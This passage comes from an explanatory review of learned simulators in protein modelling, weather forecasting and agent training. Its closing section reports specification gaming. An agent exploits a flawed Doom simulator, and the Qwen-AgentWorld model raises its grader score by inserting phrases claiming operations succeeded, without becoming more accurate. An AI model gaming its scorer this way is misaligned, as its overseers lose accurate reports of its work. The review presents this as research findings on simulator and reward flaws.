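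The Anton simulations provided a better test of the proportions. Lewis and colleagues trained a version of the model on 11 of the 12 proteins, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each protein. The average error was 0.74 kcal/mol, about the same as the difference between two standard force fields. BioEmu needed a minute to an hour on one GPU for each protein, whereas molecular dynamics would have needed 2,000 to more than 100,000 hours. This comparison leaves out the training simulations, so BioEmu saves computing time overall only if it is used for many proteins.

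In the same test, a version trained only on AlphaFold's structures, without the simulations, found each protein's folded shape but did poorly on the unfolded and partly folded ones. Hardly any measured structures exist for those, because a chain that keeps changing shape is hard to capture, so simulations took the place of the missing measurements.

Simulation also introduced errors. For complexin II, a flexible protein involved in signalling between nerve cells, one standard force field kept the chain too compact and rigid, and another tended to unwind parts known to form coils. The researchers therefore trusted experiments more than simulations for the proportions of protein in each shape, and used measured stabilities to correct some of the simulated data. On mutants not used in training, BioEmu's stability predictions were off by less than 0.9 kcal/mol on average, and their rank correlation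 with the measured values was about 0.6.

### Independent tests

*Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested BioEmu on ten proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule. BioEmu found both shapes for nine of them. But it produced the bound shape more often in every case, even though no other molecule was present and the unbound shape should have been more stable. The proportions closely followed the mix of shapes in the structure databases. Laboratories often solve the same protein many times with different molecules attached, so BioEmu's output seems to partly reflect which structures people chose to record.

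BioEmu also failed to distinguish mutations that drive cancer from harmless ones in three proteins. This is weaker evidence, because a mutation can cause cancer without greatly changing the shapes a single chain takes. An outside comparison in *DyProL* was more favourable. For two of three example proteins, BioEmu covered both the bound and unbound shapes, while three other networks missed at least one of those shapes.

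In another test by Zha and colleagues, BioEmu's pattern of flexible and rigid regions agreed well with simulations for 39 of 50 proteins. This suggests that BioEmu can identify flexible regions, but it doesn't show that BioEmu gets the proportions of each shape right. *Looking Under the Streetlight* (Olsson, Noé and colleagues, 2026) examined a protein with three long-lived shapes and found that the usual measure of flexibility, which Zha and colleagues used, was nearly the same in all three, so a model that produced only one of the shapes could still score well.

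The simulations used in such tests are also often too short. Olsson and colleagues, who include leading researchers from both the BioEmu and the Anton work, describe a model that predicted protein shapes missing from its reference simulations. The shapes looked like mistakes until much longer simulations confirmed them. For the proteins that matter most, it is impractical to run a simulation long enough to check a learned model, so Olsson and colleagues regard laboratory measurements as the main reference.

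### From shapes to motion

*BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of proteins and to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. BioEmu2 can also work as a learned simulator. Given a molecule's shape and a length of time, it generates a shape the molecule might have reached by then, without computing the motion in between. One step can cover several microseconds.

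In one demonstration, the researchers placed two small molecules beside an open adenylate kinase. The enzyme closed within 50 microseconds in about 40% of 50 runs, and never closed without the molecules. In another, a protein fragment called PUMA started near its partner, MCL-1, and attached correctly in 78% of 500 runs. Each of these runs simulated 6.5 milliseconds, for a total of more than three seconds. Ordinary molecular dynamics would need over $10^{15}$ steps to simulate that much time.

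It is uncertain whether real molecules behave this way. BioEmu2 learned about motion from simulations that nearly all lasted a microsecond or less. Over 100 nanoseconds, the motion it predicted was about as fast as in molecular dynamics for most of 78 systems, though it was sometimes too fast. For slow processes such as binding, Gastegger and colleagues describe its predictions as hypotheses that need independent checks.

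For proteins and protein complexes, BioEmu2 also found only about half as many of the simulated shapes as an equally large sample from molecular dynamics would contain. For proteins with small molecules attached, it found more of them than such a sample would contain. BioEmu2's developers reported all these results.

### What still needs the laboratory

These systems are most reliable on the folded shapes of ordinary proteins, which they learned from laboratory records and the sequences of related species. Their information about unfolded shapes and movement came mostly from simulation. Measurements still seem to matter a great deal for getting the proportions of different shapes right. The first BioEmu remains better than BioEmu2 on single proteins, probably because, as Gastegger and colleagues suggest, its developers adjusted it to measured stabilities and have not yet done the same for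 BioEmu2.

Researchers still need laboratory experiments to establish how long slow changes take and how most mutations shift a protein between its folded shapes. More simulation would help with some of this, but Lewis and colleagues expect the computation it requires to limit how much training data it can provide for large complexes. They consider faster experimental methods essential.

A single fact about a molecule can sometimes correct a prediction. For one complex of 4,020 amino acids, BioEmu2's predicted structure was off by 71 ångströms. When the researchers specified one contact between two of its chains, the error fell to 5 ångströms.

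## Weather: physical simulation, learned forecasts and forecasts from sensor readings alone

Weather services have simulated the atmosphere since the 1950s. In the past few years, neural networks have matched or beaten those simulations on many measures while using a tiny fraction of the computation. AlphaFold had similar success with proteins after learning from structures measured in laboratories, but most weather networks learn from a record that a physical simulation helped to produce.

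### Solving the equations on a grid

Numerical weather prediction, the traditional method, divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, carries heat and moisture with it, and cools as it rises. A computer uses equations for these processes to calculate each box's values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast.

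The first such forecasts needed 24 hours of computing to predict one quantity one day ahead, on a grid with points 700 km apart (Allen, Markou and colleagues, *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, 2025). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now uses points about 9 km apart at 137 heights, which makes roughly 860 million boxes. Halving the distance between points takes about eight times the computing power (*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, 2026), because there are four times as many boxes and each time step has to be half as long.

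Many clouds are still smaller than a box. The program can't simulate them individually, so it estimates their combined effect from the box's average temperature and humidity, using formulas partly fitted to observations. This coarse-graining introduces errors because the averages don't fully determine what the clouds will do.

The equations also need starting values for every box. ECMWF uses more than 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024, *GraphDOP*), but the simulation needs over four billion starting values, even with only five quantities per box. Satellites measure most of these quantities indirectly, through the radiation that leaves the atmosphere.

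Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, which corrects the previous forecast using new observations and gives more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. For a single temperature, the combined estimate is

$$T = \frac{T_f/\sigma_f^2 + T_o/\sigma_o^2}{1/\sigma_f^2 + 1/\sigma_o^2}$$

where $T_f$ is the forecast, $T_o$ the observation, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ their typical errors. If the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer shows 13°C with a typical error of 1 degree, the estimate is 12.4°C. ECMWF's method, called 4D-Var, does something similar for the whole atmosphere. It searches for a starting state that is close to the previous forecast and from which the simulation would reproduce the observations made over several hours. The simulation therefore helps to estimate the weather in places where nobody measured it. Meteorologists call the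 result an analysis.

### Learning from a reanalysis

A reanalysis applies one version of this procedure to decades of old observations. ECMWF's ERA5, which covers 1940 to the present, is the main training set for learned forecasts. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes the weather at two moments six hours apart, which shows how the weather is changing, and predicts the weather six hours after the second. It then uses that prediction to make the next one. GraphCast contains no equations of motion or formulas for clouds.

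*GraphCast* (2022) reports that the network beat the most accurate single physical forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a 10-day forecast in under a minute. A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so weather services also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts with slightly different starting states or models. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that ensembles from its GenCast model were better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* makes the weaker claim that learned ensembles are "competitive" with physical ones.

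In 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It had trained AIFS on ERA5 and then on its more recent analyses. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner and Zampieri, 2026) describes a version that adds waves, sea ice and the surface of the ocean. For nearly every marine quantity tested, this version could forecast about a day further ahead than physical models with similar accuracy.

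Physical models still have some advantages. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found cases in which the IFS predicted wind speeds near the ground better than AIFS did. Learned systems also reproduce errors in their training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, which tested three learned systems on extreme rainfall in Dubai, warns that ERA5 may miss the highest rainfall totals. A network that learns from ERA5 could therefore underestimate rainfall in the worst storms even if it reproduces ERA5 perfectly.

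A forecast that takes a minute to run also needs a starting state, which takes much longer to produce. AIFS gets its starting state from the IFS, and Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) say in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that AIFS still has a "hard dependency" on 4D-Var. If ECMWF switched off its physical model, AIFS could not run unless another weather service supplied a starting state. AIFS therefore depends on simulation both for its training data and for the starting state of every forecast.

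ERA5 uses a physical simulation to fill in the places between observations, and new observations keep pulling the simulation back towards the real weather. A network trained on ERA5 can therefore outperform the simulation, because it learns how the weather actually changed, including in situations where the physical model tends to go wrong.

### Aardvark: observations in, reanalysis in training

A system that forecasts directly from observations is a better test of whether simulation is necessary. Aardvark Weather, which Allen and colleagues introduced in *Nature*, has three parts. The first turns readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into an estimate of the current weather on a global grid. The second moves this estimate forward a day at a time, and the third converts the results into forecasts for individual weather stations. Once trained, Aardvark needs no forecast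 or analysis from a physical model.

But its training relied heavily on ERA5. The first part learned to reproduce ERA5's weather from the raw observations, and the second learned to predict one day of ERA5 from the day before. Only the third part was trained to predict raw station readings. Allen and colleagues chose this method because many instruments have short records. The observations they used began in 2007, whereas they could train on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards.

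Aardvark used about 8% of the observations available to physical systems. In tests on data from 2018, it matched or beat the American physical model at most forecast lengths for nearly all the main quantities, and came close to ECMWF's more accurate model. It did worse on the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard guide to large weather systems.

These global tests also treated ERA5 as the correct answer, which probably favoured Aardvark because it had learned to imitate ERA5. Allen and colleagues report that in 2018 ERA5 differed little from ECMWF's operational analysis. The station forecasts were checked more independently, against actual thermometers and wind gauges. They were better than simple baselines for up to ten days and competitive with ECMWF's forecasts after a correction for each station's usual error.

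A full Aardvark forecast takes about one second on four graphics processors. ECMWF's takes about 1,000 node-hours, where a node is one machine in a supercomputer. But Aardvark's grid is 15 times coarser. By the eightfold rule, a grid that coarse would by itself cut a physical model's computation by a factor of about 3,400, though it would also make the model less accurate.

### GraphDOP: learning to predict the instruments

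ECMWF's GraphDOP goes further, because it doesn't use reanalysis as input or as a training target. Alexe and colleagues trained it on observations from 2004 to 2021. From 12 hours of readings, it predicts what the instruments will record over the next 12, including the radiation satellites will measure. To do this well, it has to combine readings from different instruments and predict where the clouds will move.

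ERA5 still had a small part in preparing the data. For some kinds of conventional observations, the researchers discarded readings that were wildly different from a forecast by the ERA5 system. They expect to remove this step eventually. They also made some versions of the satellite data with corrections from data assimilation. They checked some forecasts against ERA5 and others against instruments.

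The network's forecasts suggest that it formed a world model of the atmosphere. It predicted detailed high-altitude winds over the Pacific, where hardly anyone measures them directly, and the pattern resembled ERA5's. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) found that different kinds of observation feed into a common internal representation of the weather.

The first version of GraphDOP predicted most quantities better than seasonal averages did for about five days. For temperature near the ground one day ahead, its error was 15% lower than the IFS's. But GraphDOP had observations about five hours newer, and the comparison used uncorrected IFS forecasts. Alexe and colleagues note that standard statistical corrections reduce IFS errors at weather stations by 10% to 15%. GraphDOP predicted the general path and strengthening of Hurricane Ian in 2022, but the storm in its forecast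 moved much too slowly.

A later version of GraphDOP did better. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the IFS at the same resolution, using observations from June 2022. For temperature near the ground in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's error started at 1.8 degrees and the IFS's at 2.4, and the errors became equal by the fourth day. GraphDOP's forecasts of wind near the ground were better for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, the two systems were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS was better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, perhaps partly because few of its observations describe conditions such as snow.

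### What 2026 added

By April 2026, ECMWF was running a prototype of GraphDOP every day, with forecasts ready ten minutes after the last observations arrived. It had also built AIFS-DOP, a version of AIFS trained on observations instead of a reanalysis. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that AIFS-DOP reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day. The reconstruction included storm tracks, El Niño and the effects of volcanic eruptions, but it was smoother than ERA5 in places, made hurricanes too weak, and was too humid in dry regions. ECMWF still plans to use ERA5 and its successor as the main basis for weather research and AI training.

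AIFS-DOP starts with a two-day warm-up on past observations, according to *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026). A 12-hour window leaves gaps, which a longer history helps to fill without a physical forecast. Alexe and colleagues had already suspected that the short window limited GraphDOP.

Microsoft's ObsCast comes closest to forecasting without physical simulation at any stage, but it covers only one region at a time and forecasts up to 18 hours ahead. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, 2026) first trained one network to estimate weather between stations, using station readings as the correct answers, then trained a second to predict the first one's maps. Across the United States, ObsCast generally predicted temperature, wind and humidity near the ground better than three operational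 physical models. At stations, however, its temperature forecasts became slightly worse than those of the best American regional model after 14 hours. Its rainfall forecasts stayed ahead for four to eight hours.

ObsCast's errors were largest relative to that model near the Canadian border, because it received no continuous data about weather arriving from Canada. The United States has unusually many weather stations, so these results may not apply to regions with few.

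Google's newest system, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. The network starts from ECMWF's analysis and adds satellite images from the following hours. The latest available analysis is 6 to 12 hours old, but the images are only about an hour old, so the network can produce a new forecast every hour. It also learns from station readings. At first it made large systematic errors in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The researchers greatly reduced these errors by adding artificial stations with values from ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses.

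A weather forecast can therefore be skilful without simulation, but simulation still helps most where observations are sparse. Better observations may eventually matter more than better models. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better model could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, while knowing the atmosphere's starting state more accurately could add four or five. They note that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations.

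### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The starting state matters so much because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences grow exponentially. In a calculation for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger explains this with a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L = 5$ cm from the next. The rules are simple geometry, and the aim is to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

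Suppose two balls approach a disk along parallel paths a tiny distance $d_0$ apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions and move apart on the way to the next disk. If they hit at points separated by an angle $d\theta$ around the disk, then $d_0$ is at most $R\,d\theta$. Their directions afterwards differ by $2\,d\theta$, so after a distance $L$ they are $2L\,d\theta$ apart. The distance between them has grown by at least a factor of $2L/R$, which is 5. After $N$ bounces it is

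$$d_N \ge 5^N d_0$$

An atom is about $10^{-10}$ metres wide. Starting from an uncertainty of that size, 12 bounces give $5^{12}\times10^{-10}$ metres, or about 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Enormous improvements in precision buy only a few more bounces:

| Uncertainty in the starting position | Bounces before it reaches about 2 cm |
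|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| $10^{-17}$ metres | 22 |

Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, makes 12 bounces the limit for any intelligence. That limit is too low. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, the principle allows a precision of roughly $10^{-17}$ metres, which gives the last row of the table. Vibrations and irregularities in the disks would limit a real player to far fewer bounces. But his main point holds, since even perfect equipment would add only about ten bounces.

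### Two weeks of weather

Each fivefold improvement in precision makes one more pinball bounce predictable, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that successive improvements in weather measurements would extend forecasts by less and less. Errors in small features, such as individual thunderstorms, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to those systems. Even a nearly perfect measurement of the atmosphere's starting state would therefore allow forecasts only a limited time ahead. Allen and colleagues put the theoretical limit at about 15 days.

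The limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Meteorologists can still predict that July will be warmer than January, and sometimes that a week next month will probably be wetter than usual. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) extends ECMWF's learned forecasts to these longer timescales.

In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting state of each forecast to make GraphCast's predictions match the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained skilful for more than 30 days. But they needed to know the later weather to make the adjustments, so the method can't forecast next month's weather. The result shows only that GraphCast can reach the right weather from some starting state.

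The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% after four days. In an earlier test, Tobias Selz and Craig had found that very small errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather compared with a physical simulation. A model with that fault would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The experiment suggests that starting states could be improved, but the two-week limit still looks sound.

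### Does chaos limit what an intelligent system can do?

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson conclude from cases like these that no intelligence can do much better than people at some tasks, because cognitive skill depends partly on prediction and chaos limits how accurate some predictions can be. They accept that many other tasks leave much room for improvement. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate.

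Several readers replied that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict everything it deals with. It can choose plans that work whatever the unpredictable part does, or keep a system in a state where it behaves predictably. Heninger's own account of pinball supports this. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, avoiding the part of the table where it bounces chaotically.

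An agent that can keep intervening also needs much less precision. To aim a ball once and predict 12 bounces to within about 2 cm, a player must know its position to within an atom's width. If the player could measure and nudge the ball after every bounce, an accuracy of 0.2 mm would be enough to keep it within a millimetre of the intended path, because the error would grow only fivefold before the next correction. This works only while the player can reach the ball, and an opponent could undo each nudge with their own.

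Chaos limits forecasting much more than it limits achieving goals. It does rule out plans that depend on a long, exact forecast of a chaotic system and leave no chance to correct course. Nobody can yet steer the atmosphere the way a player steers a ball, so people mostly prepare for the range of weather they might get. For example, a city with good drains can manage without knowing which day next month will bring heavy rain.

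## Board games, video games and office software: agents that practise in a simulator

Scientists simulate proteins and the atmosphere to predict what will happen. An AI agent can also use a simulator to practise, as pilots do. Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that led to good results more likely. This takes many attempts, so developers want a place where attempts use few resources and mistakes do no harm. A chess simulator can be exact, but simulators for most other tasks are approximations, and often they are themselves learned.

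### Chess, where the rules are the whole world

AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, started with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and learned by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program looks ahead 800 times. Each time it follows one line of play, using the rules to work out the positions. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far or that it has seldom tried. It then picks its move in proportion to how often it tried each one. When the game ends, the rules give the true result $z$, and training adjusts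 the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of look-aheads that went to move $a$. (The full formula also has a penalty for large internal numbers.) The first term improves the estimate of who is winning and the second improves the choice of moves.

Suppose the network gave a knight move a probability of 10%, and 400 of the 800 look-aheads began with that move. Training then pushes the 10% towards 50%. Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network would pick without it, so the network improves by learning to match the results. The improved network then makes the next look-aheads better.

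AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished version won 28 games and drew the other 72. AlphaZero examined only a tiny fraction of the possible positions during training. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about $10^{47}$. If a game lasts 100 moves, counting both sides, AlphaZero's look-aheads examined at most about $3.5\times10^{12}$ positions, or one in $3\times10^{34}$.

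AlphaZero could learn chess this way because the rules are complete, every game starts from the same known position, both players see the whole board, and the rules decide who has won. It could in principle calculate anything an experiment might reveal about chess. Optimists who compare the real world to chess, as Isaac King does, leave this out. An AI studying a disease would lack most of these advantages.

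### Learning the rules by playing

DeepMind's later program MuZero had no copy of the rules to plan with. As *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains, MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers and learns to predict how each action would change that list. From each predicted list it estimates the best move, the eventual result and any points gained. The list doesn't need enough detail to redraw the screen, so it can leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice of action. MuZero still played chess, shogi and Go better than any person, and it outperformed earlier systems on Atari video games.

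MuZero learned chess by playing the actual game, with ordinary software applying the rules to every move and scoring the result. People sometimes say it mastered chess without knowing the rules, but that is true only of its planning. Unlike AlphaZero, which was given the rules to plan with, MuZero had to plan using what it learned from play.

### Minecraft from stored recordings

In the video game Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world made of blocks. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, because they first have to gather materials and make a series of better tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the first program to find diamonds without human examples. The program practised inside a simulator it had learned, but it also kept collecting new experience in the real game, where it took up to 100 million steps. At 20 steps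 a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft without playing the live game. It learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, with a record of every key press and mouse movement. The researchers first trained a network to simulate the game by predicting the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to predict what a human would do next and when a task had succeeded. Finally, the agent practised in the simulator. Each practice run began at a moment from the recordings, the simulator generated the consequences of the agent's actions, and the network's own prediction of success served as the score.

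The agent then played 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft, guided by a list of intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron one in 29%. It got a diamond in only 0.7%, but no earlier agent had got one by learning from recordings alone. An OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube play seldom got further than making sticks. Simulated practice also made the agent better than the same network trained only to imitate human players, especially at getting the hardest items.

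The agent learned without live play, but the recordings it learned from came from people who had spent 2,541 hours trying things in the game and seeing what happened. The recordings therefore contain the results of many small experiments. With the players' actions for 100 of those hours and plain video for the rest, the simulator gained 85% or 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on how the researchers measured image quality. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed far less video with recorded actions than video without them.

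Dreamer 4's simulator takes in only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a building that left the view earlier may look different when the player turns back. Earlier Minecraft simulators took in at most 1.6 seconds. A human player attempted 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulator, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The player completed five in the best earlier simulator, where large structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed a few blocks. Because its memory is so short, Dreamer 4's simulator can't reliably reproduce a whole 20-minute search for a diamond. The agent practises short stretches and relies on a separate estimate of future success for what would happen after each one.

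Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates many more kinds of scene. A user describes a place in words and can then move around in it. DeepMind said the scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. But Hafner and colleagues write that video models of this kind do not yet reliably reproduce the exact physics of object interactions. Genie 3 also accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. An agent could practise finding its way around such a scene, but not the detailed work of crafting a pickaxe.

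### Language models that imitate computers

An agent that does office work mostly reads text and issues commands, so a language model can simulate the computer. This is useful even when the real software exists, because some software is private, some actions can't be undone, and real programs seldom produce the particular failures an agent needs to practise handling.

Li and colleagues trained small language models to imitate a household, a science laboratory and an online shop, and measured how much real experience these simulators needed. They collected sessions in which GPT-4o used the real environments, including those in which it failed. The household and laboratory simulators stopped improving after about 20,000 sessions, while the shop simulator improved up to roughly 70,000. A simulator of general software tools was still improving at 160,000 examples.

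They also trained agents on 1,000 successful sessions from either the real laboratory environment or its simulator, and the two groups did equally well. Agents trained on 1,000 of each did better. But the simulator had itself learned from 40,000 real sessions, so it reduces the need for real sessions only if developers use it to generate many more sessions than that, or to train many agents.

In June 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a much larger attempt that imitates seven kinds of environment, including search engines, command lines, phones and desktop computers. The team trained it on more than ten million recorded interactions and on documents about subjects such as law and medicine. They then trained it further to reason before each prediction and rewarded it for accurate predictions.

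To test it, the team took 2,170 steps from real sessions and had GPT-5.2 compare each prediction with what the real environment returned. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 without the special training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It did best on software engineering, with 68.5, and worst on search, with 37.8. A search engine's results depend on what is on the web that day, which the simulator can't predict.

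### Did simulated practice beat real practice?

The Qwen team then had a smaller model practise in several simulated environments and tested it on tasks outside the simulator.

| What the agent practised with | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated office set-ups, from a general-purpose model | QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 47.9 | 47.8 |
| The same, from Qwen-AgentWorld | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
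| Simulated software tools, no special instructions | MCPMark (tasks with many tool calls) | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| The same, with targeted changes | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Invented worlds with a simulated search engine | WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| A live search engine | WideSearch | 34.0 | 45.6 |

The targeted changes included false errors, incomplete replies and operations that failed halfway. They seem to have made a large difference. On another test of tool use, practice without them lowered the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5, and practice with them raised it to 36.1. But the team based the instructions for these changes on real sessions in which stronger models had succeeded, and specified the state the software should end up in. The instructions therefore gave the simulator correct information as well as obstacles, so the comparison can't show how much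 the obstacles alone helped.

The claim that simulated practice beat real practice rests on the two WideSearch results. Two copies of the same model practised searching, one with a live search engine and the other in 1,000 invented worlds, each built around a database of a few hundred made-up facts, such as smartphone sales in 2029. The simulator had instructions to return summaries that hinted at an answer without giving it, so the agent had to open the pages. By the end, that agent was opening about four pages per task, up from 2.5, while the agent with the live search engine had dropped to 1.5 because real summaries often contained the answer.

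The claim is accurate for this comparison, which covers one model, one test and the first 60 training steps. The two copies can't have practised on the same questions, since one set of questions had answers only in invented worlds. The probable cause of the advantage also doesn't require a simulator, because a developer could shorten a real search engine's summaries before the agent sees them. The Qwen team doesn't report testing this, so its result is stronger evidence for making practice harder than for using a simulator.

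Learning to predict an environment can also help an agent that never practises in a simulator. The Qwen team trained an agent only to predict what real software had returned in recorded sessions, and its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, about what practice with the live search engine achieved. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), Lu, Lin and colleagues added this prediction task to ordinary practice in the real environment. They needed no extra sessions, because each attempt already shows what an action led to. A small model's success rate in the online shop rose from 61% to 69%, and a larger one's from 67% to 71%.

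### New skill without new facts

The agent that practised in invented worlds got better at searching the real web, although the companies and prices it had read about didn't exist. It had learned how to search. Information theory gives an exact form to this difference between skill and facts. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $D$ the data that went into building a simulator and $S$ everything the simulator produces. The mutual information $I(W;D)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. If $S$ depends on the world only through $D$, then

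$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, write the information that $D$ and $S$ together give about $W$ in two ways:

$$I(W;D)+I(W;S\mid D)=I(W;S)+I(W;D\mid S)$$

The second term on the left is the information about $W$ that $S$ adds to $D$. It is zero, because the simulator adds only calculations and random choices. The last term can't be negative, so $I(W;S)$ can't be larger than $I(W;D)$.

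Suppose a closed drawer is equally likely to contain a spoon or nothing, which is one bit of uncertainty. A housemate who is right 90% of the time says that it contains a spoon. This kind of report supplies about 0.53 bits, while opening the drawer supplies the whole bit. A simulator built from the report can generate a million kitchens, with a spoon in the drawer in 900,000 of them, but together they supply no more information about the real drawer than the report did.

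The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. Measured by mutual information, someone who has the rules therefore has no uncertainty left about chess, even if finding the best move would take longer than the age of the universe. Mutual information doesn't account for the calculation required, and AlphaZero needed only calculation to learn far more than a reader gets from the rulebook. Chess is thus consistent with the inequality, which limits the facts an agent can get from simulated practice but not the skill.

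$D$ includes everything that went into the simulator, such as its programmers' equations and the text it trained on, some of which the agent may not have had. In the office experiment, the simulator had 397 billion parameters and the agent 35 billion, so the agent may have learned some facts from the simulator as well as skill. The limit also stays fixed only as long as the data does. MuZero and the 2023 Minecraft program kept returning to the real game, where each attempt could add new data.

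### Succeeding only in the simulator

An agent that practises in a faulty simulator can learn to exploit its faults. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of a game based on Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from throwing any, but this didn't work in the real game. Making the simulator more random reduced the problem.

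An agent can overestimate its chosen plan's chance of success even when its simulator is right on average. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans that would each succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimates of their chances are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which will usually be around 82%. With only ten plans, it would be around 65%. The more plans the agent considers, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the plan's real chance of success.

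AlphaZero had a milder form of this problem, because its network's estimates contained errors even though its rules were exact. A traditional chess program scores a position by taking the best reply at every turn, and Silver and colleagues point out that this carries the largest errors through to the final decision. AlphaZero averages the estimates from many lines of play, so the errors tend to cancel.

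During training, a language model scored Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The Qwen team responded partly by basing a tenth of the score on checks that a program could carry out.

Agents can also benefit from a simulator's errors without training in it. Li and colleagues built a simulator of TextWorld, a text adventure game, and GPT-4o-mini completed every task in it. When they repeated GPT-4o-mini's actions in the real game, only 69% of the tasks succeeded. Presumably the simulator had accepted actions that the game did not allow.

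Errors also build up over a long run, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. If a simulator gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $q^n$. The household simulator's accuracy of 99.87% gives a 94% chance of 50 correct steps, and the laboratory's 98.6% gives 49%. The shop's 79% gives only a 9% chance of ten correct steps.

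The formula underestimates how often the agent's plan will work, because many errors make no difference, such as a wrong price on a product the agent ignores. Agents' plans from the laboratory simulator succeeded in the real environment about 91% as often as agents did when they worked there directly. For the shop, with GPT-4o as the agent, the figure was 56%, but it rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the simulator with real search results.

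The range of recorded behaviour matters too. GPT-4o-mini often did things that GPT-4o would not have done, so a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's sessions had seen few examples of them. In the laboratory, GPT-4o-mini's simulated plans worked only 49% as often as its real attempts. Training the simulator on sessions from four different agents raised this to 81%, though GPT-4o-mini's real attempts completed only about an eighth of the tasks.

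Dreamer 4's developers took similar precautions. Half of their data was recordings of players completing a task, but they trained the simulator only on the other, unselected half, because otherwise it would have predicted success too readily. They also kept the agent's behaviour close to that of human players and added a little noise to past frames so that small errors would matter less.

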